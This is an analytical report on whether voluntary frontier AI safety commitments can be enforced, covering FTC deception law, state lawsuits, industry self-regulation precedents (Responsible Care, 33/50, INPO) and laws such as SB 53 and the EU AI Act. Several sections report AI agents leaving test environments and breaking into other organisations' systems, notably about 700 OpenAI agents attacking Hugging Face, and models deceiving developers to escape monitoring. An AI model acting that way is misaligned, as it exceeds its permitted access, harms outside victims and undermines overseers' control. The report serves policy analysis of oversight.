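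Lists of who signed the Paris Call differ because the text stayed open for signature. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch version adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. In the Dutch and Élysée versions, the signatories call for urgent results in "verification", a word missing from the Canadian version, but no version assigns anyone to do the verifying.

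### Why a vague promise is hard to enforce

Neither document specifies a penalty, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, might be able to punish a breach because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. Some commentators argued that this power made the 2023 White House commitments more than voluntary. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* notes that senior officials from seven companies publicly affirmed them at the White House. It concedes that many of the promises were vague or concerned the future, but argues that the FTC could already enforce some, such as the promise to test models internally and externally. Tech Policy Press' *Three reasons the White House AI commitments are a game changer* also argues that the commitments supported the FTC's authority.

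The FTC does not seem to have brought a case against a frontier AI company for breaking a voluntary commitment. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the agency's recent AI cases, and none involves a company that builds frontier models or a promise to a government.

Part of the reason is what the FTC has to prove. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) explains the test in comments to the agency. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It must also be material, meaning that it would probably affect what the consumer does or buys. ICLE wants narrower enforcement, but the test comes from the FTC's own policy.

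A claim that meets this test is usually specific. Workado, one of the companies in DiResta's review, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed to have developed it using a broad range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that Workado's model was trained mainly to classify academic writing. An investigator can compare such a claim with the company's records, and the claim matters to a customer who wants to check blog posts.

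Suppose a signatory of the September accord has two engineers review its models' activity one afternoon a week, and calls this "robust internal controls". The FTC would struggle to prove that the statement was false, because the accord sets no minimum for "robust". It would also have to show that the promise could mislead a reasonable consumer and that it mattered to consumers' choice of chatbot, though many chatbot users have never heard of the accord.

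Promises about the future are also harder for the FTC to act on, because a company can break one without having lied. It might sincerely promise in September to hire an auditor, then change its mind in December. The FTC would have a much better case if the company announced in January that it had hired an auditor when it had not.

Companies can also protect themselves with warnings. ICLE quotes OpenAI's statement that accuracy "will never reach 100%" and finds similar disclaimers from Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI's Grok. These disclaimers concern wrong answers, but a company could attach a similar warning to a safety claim. A warning buried in the terms of service may not protect the company, because the FTC proposed in July 2026 that disclosures must be clear and conspicuous.

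### What the FTC and the states are pursuing

The FTC's present priorities make a case over a safety pledge less likely. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the FTC to review old investigations and orders, and to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. The agency now objected to treating a tool as unlawful merely because someone might misuse it.

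The FTC still pursues companies that lie about what their products can do. It accused Air AI and its owners of making false claims about earnings and refunds, and they agreed to a proposed order with an $18 million judgment. A media company agreed to pay $880,000 over an advertising service that it said could listen to people's conversations. The FTC said the service could not do this. A frontier developer that falsely claimed to have run a safety test would be a similar case, but one that ran a poor test probably would not.

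In the Rytr case, the FTC relied on an earlier dissent by Andrew Ferguson, who had since become its chair. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the AI task force and attended the December meeting. Any FTC case against a signatory would involve an official who had helped oversee the accord. This might make the agency better informed about a breach, but also less willing to embarrass the White House by exposing one.

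State attorneys general have similar powers over deceptive claims and have been more active. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

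These suits are the closest real cases to a lawsuit over a broken safety promise, but they concern what OpenAI allegedly told the public about a product, not what it promised a government about testing future models. If the states win, companies will have a strong reason to be careful about calling a chatbot safe. The judgment may do little to make them keep a promise to hire an auditor.

In its July proposal, the FTC calls for a single national framework and warns against a "patchwork" of state rules. ICLE also wants uniform rules but doubts that the proposal could override state laws, since a company can usually obey both those laws and the FTC Act.

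### The break-in at Hugging Face

In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The incident was a test of what happens when a company causes the kind of harm its many safety promises were supposed to prevent.

OpenAI promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models for dangers, including hacking, and share information about them. At Seoul in 2024, it promised to keep severe risks below thresholds it would set itself. Neither promise clearly covers an agent that escapes a test and enters another company's systems. A critic could argue that OpenAI's testing was too weak to count. OpenAI could reply that it had tested for hacking and that no one had promised testing would be free of accidents.

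The signatories of the September accord promised to keep their models from hacking "or access[ing] technical systems in unintended ways". That would have covered the break-in, but OpenAI signed the accord afterwards. Mascellino connects the wording to disclosures by three signatories. OpenAI and Meta had reported models reaching beyond their test environments, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. These incidents therefore seem to have shaped the promise, which was supposed to prevent such behaviour.

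OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a post about the Hugging Face break-in, but an incident with an outside victim is hard to keep secret. Reporting a near miss that nobody else could have discovered would show more openness.

The public learned about possible warning signs later, from the New York Times rather than OpenAI. On the day of the accord, the newspaper reported that the company had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the break-in. According to Duball's summary, company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing, which then took place without appropriate security checks. If the report is right, OpenAI staff noticed the problem in time, but no one outside the company who could have acted on it knew about it.

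The clearest legal consequence so far is a class action in a California court in San Francisco. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed it, alleging that the break-in violated a California law against unauthorised access to computers. They also cite the state's frontier AI law to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the agent acted autonomously. European officials have also taken an interest. No regulator is publicly known to have fined OpenAI over the incident.

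Both laws in the San Francisco case would apply even if OpenAI had never signed a pledge. A voluntary commitment could still help the plaintiffs indirectly, because voluntary standards often become reference points for regulators and courts, according to BBB National Programs. The plaintiffs could use OpenAI's earlier promises to show that it knew hacking was a danger. The September accord would help them less than it would help later victims, because it came too late to show what developers considered reasonable at the time.

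OpenAI may have become more cautious. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Sam Altman said the next day that the company was "pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model. Rugaber and colleagues do not link the decision to Hugging Face. OpenAI could have been responding to the break-in, to the lawsuit, or to a problem specific to the new model.

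### Investors, government customers and staff

A company that sells shares can face regulatory penalties and lawsuits if it misleads investors about something important. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US investment markets, announced penalties totalling $400,000 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false statements about how they used AI. Neither firm was a frontier developer, and the cases did not involve safety commitments.

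Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share offering shows how a company can limit this risk. Duball, citing Reuters, reports that the prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and acknowledged that autonomous AI could cause real harm through errors or misalignment. This is useful information that a pledge might never have produced. But the disclosure also protects Anthropic, because investors warned that an agent might cause damage will find it harder to claim they were misled when one does. Securities law gives companies a reason to be honest about their risks but not the same reason to reduce them, and it compensates investors rather than the people an agent harms.

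Government buyers could refuse to buy from a developer that had broken its commitments, but the September accord does not require this, at least as news accounts describe it. The most severe action a government customer has taken so far was the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, after the company insisted on keeping its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A developer could reasonably conclude that a government is more likely to punish it for keeping a commitment that hinders the government than for breaking one that protects the public.

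Employees are often the first to know about a breach, because they can see whether a test took place, how long it lasted and whether a manager cut it short. The Hugging Face case shows the weakness of relying on them. Their warnings did no good inside the company, and the emails became public only after the damage. The Paris signatories' promise of confidential channels addresses this, since a government warned early could ask questions before a release. For that to work, an official would need the power to act on what staff report, and the declaration does not create such a post.

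### Public criticism and the statement on Anthropic

Criticism needs no legal authority, and it sometimes seems to work. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro a week after Fortune accused it of breaking its promises, and earlier than planned. This was an unusually easy case for critics, because anyone could see that the model card was missing and Google could supply it with little effort.

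On 18 November 2026 critics issued a statement, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also point to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

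The timing made the statement more likely to hurt Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares and which attracts staff and customers partly through its reputation for caution. The public was also receptive. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But Anthropic is not known to have restored its promise, and nobody has yet traced the loss of a customer, recruit or investor to the statement. Anthropic could lose its position in the AI race by restoring the promise, a much greater sacrifice than Google made by publishing a document early.

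Anthropic was also easier to criticise because it had promised more than most companies. It had published a commitment to pause, so critics could compare the old text with the new one. Cohere's framework never described any conditions for halting development or release, so nobody can accuse Cohere of abandoning them. Critics who focus only on broken promises will tend to overlook companies that made none.

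### Promising less to avoid liability

Legal penalties for broken promises would give companies an even stronger reason to make vague ones. If a company knows that a court may hold it to "we will give an outside laboratory three weeks to test each model", its lawyers will suggest "we may work with outside laboratories where appropriate". ICLE warns that an overbroad approach to deception could lead AI providers to give consumers less information. Even without the threat of a penalty, the phrase "will aim to" in the December deadlines leaves companies room to miss them.

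This objection applies much less to liability for harm than to liability for promises. After the accord, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the dangers of AI. A developer that must pay for the damage its agents do owes the money whether or not it signed anything, so it cannot avoid liability by promising less. The class action over Hugging Face relies on this kind of liability, while the FTC's power over deceptive claims mostly applies to companies that chose to make claims.

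Pledges can also be written so that companies have to report facts. A company that promises "robust" controls gives a regulator very little to check. If it instead promises to name its auditor by 31 December, and later to report what the auditor examined, it will have to make specific factual claims. Investors and customers could rely on those claims, and a regulator could act if they were false. The company could still say nothing, but a missed deadline would be easy to notice.

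## When have voluntary programmes worked in other industries?

Voluntary programmes have a mixed record in older industries. Nuclear operators' inspections of one another have probably helped make American plants safer, but a regulator that can shut plants down backs up those inspections. The chemical industry's best-known programme had no outside checks on its members, who cut their pollution no faster than other companies. Researchers could establish this because US law makes factories report their emissions, but almost no comparable figures exist for frontier AI.

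### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies suffered too, because most of the public did not distinguish between companies. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Jennifer Nash observes in a chapter published by the National Academies that trade associations have adopted environmental codes mainly in industries like this one, which the public and government distrust or consider unsafe.

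The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it compulsory for members. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme that listed more than 100 management practices but set no required results. Members had to keep reducing their waste and releases, for example, but each decided by how much, and a campaign to save office paper could count. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to verify it. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

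King and Lenox studied 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies, using the emissions that factories reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. To avoid scoring large companies worse merely for their size, they estimated what a factory of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit in that year, and scored each factory by how far it was above or below that level.

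The companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that did not, and they tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. This is the opposite of the selection effect in the White House scores, where the best-suited companies signed first. King and Lenox suggest that a company with a poor record may gain the most from joining, because membership acts as a "smoke screen" that makes it look like other companies. After an accident, the company can also cite its membership to show that it followed accepted practice. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats this as one of three persistent problems. Bad performers join to shield themselves from criticism (adverse selection), members stop trying after joining (moral hazard), and other companies enjoy the better reputation without contributing to it (free riding).

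Responsible Care's members tended to be dirtier companies, which have more easy improvements to make, so a simple comparison would have favoured them. King and Lenox therefore controlled for each company's starting emissions, size and sector, and for how well known it was. Members still improved more slowly than non-members. When the researchers also controlled for every fixed difference between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But this stricter method relied only on the companies that joined or left after 1990, so it had little data. The results are much better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it down.

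Over the same ten years, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest, as one possible explanation, that Responsible Care drew attention to the companies outside it and put them under pressure. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's benefit.

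Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, which would make them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox did not measure accidents or worker safety.

By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report credited this research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. Criticism backed by outcome data may therefore have led to improvements that a decade of self-assessment had not.

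### The dispute over 33/50

The EPA's own voluntary programme set targets that were much easier to check. In 1991 it invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. Releases fell, but researchers have disagreed ever since about how much of the fall the programme caused.

The EPA measured the cuts from 1988, three years before the programme began, so a factory that reduced its releases by 40 percent between 1988 and 1990 had met the first target before the EPA asked for anything. Governments were already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer. Companies could also see binding limits coming for other hazardous air pollutants, including some on the list, so they had reasons to cut early whether or not they took part.

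Earlier studies recorded whether a company had joined, and found mixed results. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) recorded which factories took part, and found that they reduced their releases significantly faster than others did. The effect shrank when Bi and Khanna used company-level records. This is consistent with companies enrolling only some of their factories, because counting the others as participants would dilute any effect.

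Vidovic and Khanna (2011) (a different Khanna) also used data on individual factories, but found that participation did not cause the decline in releases. They looked only at factories whose parent companies had joined, which deals with one selection effect because all the parents had been willing to sign. But if a head office ordered every factory to cut its releases, the factories that had not enrolled would improve too, and the programme would seem to have had no effect. The two studies disagree partly because they compare participants with different groups.

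Economists still disagree about whether the 33/50 programme worked, even though it had a numerical target, a deadline, a list of chemicals and years of data from before and after it began. This should lower expectations for voluntary AI programmes.

### What a regulator adds

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines what makes companies keep their promises to police themselves, using American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, and when they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

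The last finding is a problem for governments because the companies that most need to change are the least likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement. Their other findings suggest that steady surveillance helps more than threats do. A company may lose interest in a promise once the threat that prompted it has passed, but expecting regular inspections gives it a reason to keep going.

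A regulator's attention can change companies' behaviour even when they promise nothing. In a later EPA programme, the Tox-Minus Initiative, factories the agency invited cut their air emissions significantly whether or not they joined. Those that joined did better than those that declined, but only on pollutants covered by the Clean Air Act. A study that compared only these two groups would have missed much of the effect of being invited.

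Vidovic and Khanna distinguish programmes that rest on a government's power from those an industry starts to improve its image, such as Responsible Care. Mexico's Clean Industry programme is of the first kind, and effectively lets companies put off inspections and possible fines if they earn a certificate. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice can expect a similar reward, in the form of lighter scrutiny.

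### The nuclear operators' institute

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO (the NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator). The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year.

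INPO describes its methods in its own part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. An inspection team visits each plant about every two years. A full review usually involves 18 to 25 people, including staff from other operators. They watch crews respond to simulated emergencies, study how the plant handles maintenance and training, and look for signs that managers put production ahead of safety. INPO scores the plant from 1 to 5 and presents the findings to the utility's chief executive.

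INPO sends its evaluation reports to a utility-owned insurer, and the results affect what members pay for coverage. If a utility does not respond to INPO's concerns, INPO's chief executive can raise them with the utility's chief executive and then its board, and INPO can suspend the utility's membership. INPO also makes sure that the regulator, the NRC, learns of any breach of federal rules that the utility has not reported. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

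INPO says the industry has improved a great deal. The median plant can now supply more than 93 percent of its maximum output, and radiation doses and workplace accidents are near record lows. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, so INPO and the operators took steps to reverse the rise.

It is harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every US nuclear utility belongs to it, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. The regulator, the NRC, was also active throughout. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry body NEI, credits the improvement over the past 20 years to several causes, including the utilities' own safety culture, the NRC and INPO. The case for INPO therefore depends on its procedures and on long-term trends. It is plausible, but King and Lenox's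 finding that Responsible Care had not worked rests on a much better research design.

The GAO found no evidence that the NRC used INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections in 1990, but it did find signs that this could happen. In 1982 the NRC had cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar work. In about a dozen cases over two years, the NRC also decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the operators privately, so the public did not get the information.

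Officials at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) told the US Government Accountability Office that publishing INPO's reports would make utilities defensive and less candid. They may be right. INPO's system differs from most attempts to hold AI companies to account, which rely on what the companies publish. INPO's members would score badly on disclosure, because their most important inspections are confidential. The secrecy is tolerable because the insurer and the regulator can see the reports and act on them.

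### Four conditions, applied to frontier AI

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who know enough to judge it. King's later article adds that successful programmes have a forum for revising their rules. The table compares the programmes on the conditions that recur in this research.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | 33/50 | INPO | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
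|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured outcomes | Emissions, reported by law | Emissions, reported by law | Emergency shutdowns, radiation doses, accidents | Few; mostly counts of what companies disclose |
| Outside inspection | None required | None specific to the programme | Teams including staff from other operators | Some assessors, invited by the companies |
| A cost for failure | Expulsion possible but never used | None | Insurance rates, pressure on boards, possible suspension | None written into the main pledges |
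| A credible regulator | The EPA, which did not enforce the codes | The EPA, with stricter rules coming | The NRC, which can shut a plant | The AI Act in Europe; no dedicated regulator in the United States |
| Did it work? | Probably not for its members | Disputed | Probably | Too early to say for most pledges |

**Measured outcomes** are the hardest to supply. Nobody can count the biological attacks that a safeguard prevented. Serious nuclear accidents are also rare, so the nuclear industry counts lesser failures, such as emergency shutdowns. Plants must send INPO a first report of the most urgent events within six working days. AI developers could likewise report agents that leave their test environments, or safeguards that outsiders bypass. They would need common definitions and someone to check the reports. Otherwise, the company that looked hardest for failures would seem the least safe.

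AI has recently made some progress on inspection, with assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI and auditors promised under the September 2026 accord. But INPO's teams can also include staff from other nuclear operators who do the same job as the people they inspect. A frontier AI developer would be far more reluctant to let a competitor's engineers study an unreleased model, because they might learn how to build it.

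The GAO's report also suggests choosing carefully what auditors examine. In 1984 the NRC sent a team to review management controls at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Equipment failures and operator errors later disabled the system that supplied water to the plant's steam generators. The review had not revealed the danger, and the NRC moved to inspections that covered the equipment itself. An AI auditor who checks only that a company has a safety team, a written procedure and a board committee could miss a dangerous model in the same way.

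**A penalty for failure** is mostly missing from AI pledges. A developer expelled from the Frontier Model Forum would lose some shared information and perhaps some standing, but it could still sell its models. Antitrust law also makes it hard for competitors to punish one another, as King and Lenox point out, so an industry body would probably need an insurer, a customer or a government to impose the penalty. Higher premiums have an advantage over expulsion because an insurer can raise them slightly for a moderate failing, while an association will hesitate to expel a large member.

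American developers have reason to fear the government, but it does not oversee them the way the NRC oversees nuclear plants, which it licenses under a statute, holds to published rules and inspects regularly. Short and Toffel's findings suggest that routine inspection is more likely to produce lasting self-regulation than sudden pressure such as the June 2026 export order against Anthropic. In Europe, the AI Act gives the Code of Practice firmer support.

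### How far the comparison holds

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a national commission considered whether the oil industry could copy INPO. It argued that in both the oil and nuclear industries, every company's reputation depends on the "lowest-performing members", and operators cannot work without government permission (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*). It also thought that private companies had expertise a government body could never match. But it saw obstacles to copying the model, including that INPO had only 26 utilities to oversee, at 66 sites. The commission also wanted self-policing only as "an important supplement to government oversight" (Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*).

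By these standards, frontier AI looks like nuclear power in one respect, because only a few companies build the leading models. King and Lenox note that small groups organise more easily, since one or two members may care enough about the result to bear more than their share of the cost. AI companies also have knowledge that governments lack. But an American developer does not normally need permission to operate and may gain customers when a rival has an accident, so it has less to lose from a rival's mistakes than nuclear operators had.

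Competition is the strongest reason to doubt that INPO's success would transfer to AI. When INPO began, government regulation limited competition between utilities. An operator that kept a reactor closed for another month lost money, but no rival used that month to build a better reactor and take its place. AI companies say they won't pause alone because their rivals would use the time to overtake them.

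The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects reactors that run for decades, so its scores are still useful a year after an inspection. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a two-year inspection cycle would miss several generations. An AI version of INPO would have to inspect a company's methods continuously. INPO moved partly towards this in 2014, when it began monitoring plants between visits, though the reactors it monitored were still the same ones.

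The comparison could also be too pessimistic. The EPA's chemical industry figures covered thousands of factories, most of which received little outside attention. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and journalists, researchers and rivals examine each major release within hours. Google had to explain a missing model card within days, while a chemical company could neglect a Responsible Care code for years without anyone noticing. Some of the outside pressure that King and Lenox found lacking may therefore already exist in AI, at least for failures that outsiders can see.

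Responsible Care disappointed for reasons that are mostly not specific to the chemical industry. Members promised to follow practices rather than achieve results, assessed themselves, and faced no real penalty. Any company could join and share in the good reputation. Most AI pledges have the same features, and the September accord, with its teams, auditors and committees, mainly adds more practices. AI also changes faster than the chemical industry and its outcomes are vaguer, which makes it easier for a company to do the minimum. The differences between the two industries are therefore mostly reasons to expect less from self-regulation in AI, and the evidence that weak programmes fail applies to AI better than the evidence that a strong one succeeded.

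King and Lenox could detect the failure only because the government had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987, two years before Responsible Care began. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. If companies had published only their own annual assessments, signed by their chief executives, the programme would probably have looked like a success.

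## What changes when guidelines become law?

Several voluntary promises about frontier AI are now legal duties. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety policy, and the European Commission can demand documents that companies used to share voluntarily. But the companies still write most of the policies they have to follow. By early December 2026, no government was publicly known to have fined a frontier developer under these laws.

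### Three laws for frontier developers

California's law is SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The EU's AI Act covers many other uses of AI, but one part applies to developers of general-purpose models.

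| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, with most duties only for those above $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those above the same revenue threshold | All providers in the EU market, with extra duties for the most capable models, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ calculations |
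| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report serious incidents | Similar, plus filing disclosures with the state | Document the model and, for the most capable, assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
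| Who enforces it | State attorney general | Attorney general and the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with alleged breaches but no known fine | Not yet in force | Commission assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic |

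A developer with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, but at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. A $1 million fine is unlikely to worry a company of that size, although a public finding that it broke a safety law might.

New York's RAISE Act became weaker between its first and final versions. Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the maximum penalties fell by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final version also dropped the original bill's ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical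 harm.

New York goes further than California in one respect, because a new office within its Department of Financial Services can make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office could eventually tell developers in more detail what a framework must contain, and its staff would have continuing responsibility for the subject. California relies on its attorney general, who also enforces many other laws.

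### From promise to statute

The table compares three earlier voluntary promises with the duties that now cover the same subjects. The EU column includes the voluntary Code of Practice.

| Subject | Voluntary promise | SB 53 | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Seoul: publish one | Large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish one | Signatories give one to the AI Office, but may have to publish only a summary |
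| Reports on new models | White House, 2023: publish abilities, limits and safety tests, with no deadline | Publish a report no later than the day of deployment | Signatories send a safety report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market |
| Dangerous incidents | White House, 2023: "work toward" sharing information on dangers | Report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report serious incidents without undue delay, which the Code defines as two to 15 days depending on the harm |

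The biggest change is that California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they write. A company that ignored its framework under the Seoul commitments broke a promise, but in California it also breaks the law. SB 53 also forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, unless it made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds for them. The attorney general does not have to show that a statement influenced a customer's choice of chatbot. Having to show this would be a serious obstacle for the Federal Trade Commission.

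If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025 and had covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would probably have broken it by releasing the model before its model card. Google could defend the delay under the Seoul text, which did not define "deploying" or set a date for the report. SB 53 sets a date and defines deploying as making a model available to outsiders, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google called its release "experimental" and might have relied on that exception, but it would have had trouble arguing that hundreds of millions of free users were mainly evaluators.

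The law also gives companies less room to decide what counts as a frontier model. In 2025 OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. This is a crude measure of danger, and a company might not disclose the figure, but the developer knows whether its model exceeds the threshold.

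### What companies still decide

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but does not specify where those thresholds should be. A company can therefore limit what it has to comply with by promising little. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

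Under SB 53, a large developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, which the law did not require it to keep.

Some companies now have one document to comply with the law and another for their wider safety policy. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Separate documents let a company keep ambitious goals without risking a fine every time it falls short of one, but regulators may not be able to enforce the company's best-known promises.

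None of the three laws contains the Seoul promise to hold back a model if no safeguard can make it safe enough. The EU Code comes closest, because its signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge the remaining severe risks acceptable. They choose the criteria for that judgment, but the AI Office can question their reasoning, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market. In California, the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own rule against releasing a dangerous model, but only if it has such a rule.

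### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The Midas Project alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini reports that the safety documents for these releases did not give a tier for any of the four dangers.

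OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating for hacking ability. It described that framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer one as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. This is a weak answer if the newer framework is the one OpenAI must legally follow. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework also has no assessment for loss of control, so the missing tiers were a substantive gap.

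No court has ruled on the allegation, and only the attorney general can sue under SB 53. But the dispute is much narrower than most arguments about voluntary commitments, because a reader can compare what OpenAI wrote in May with what it published in June, July and September. Critics of the White House pledges had to argue about how much testing was enough. Other developers' lawyers will probably notice that OpenAI could have avoided the problem by promising less.

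### The attack that California's reporting rule missed

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to a Politico report described in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint, but nobody is known to have been hurt. Legislators had written the definition with disasters in mind, so it did not cover the attack, which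 was a serious warning of disaster.

In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it would not clearly cover an agent that escaped and damaged only its developer's own systems, which California says has also happened at OpenAI.

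The attorney general, Rob Bonta, could investigate without the amendment. His office announced an investigation in September and then served a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed 27.

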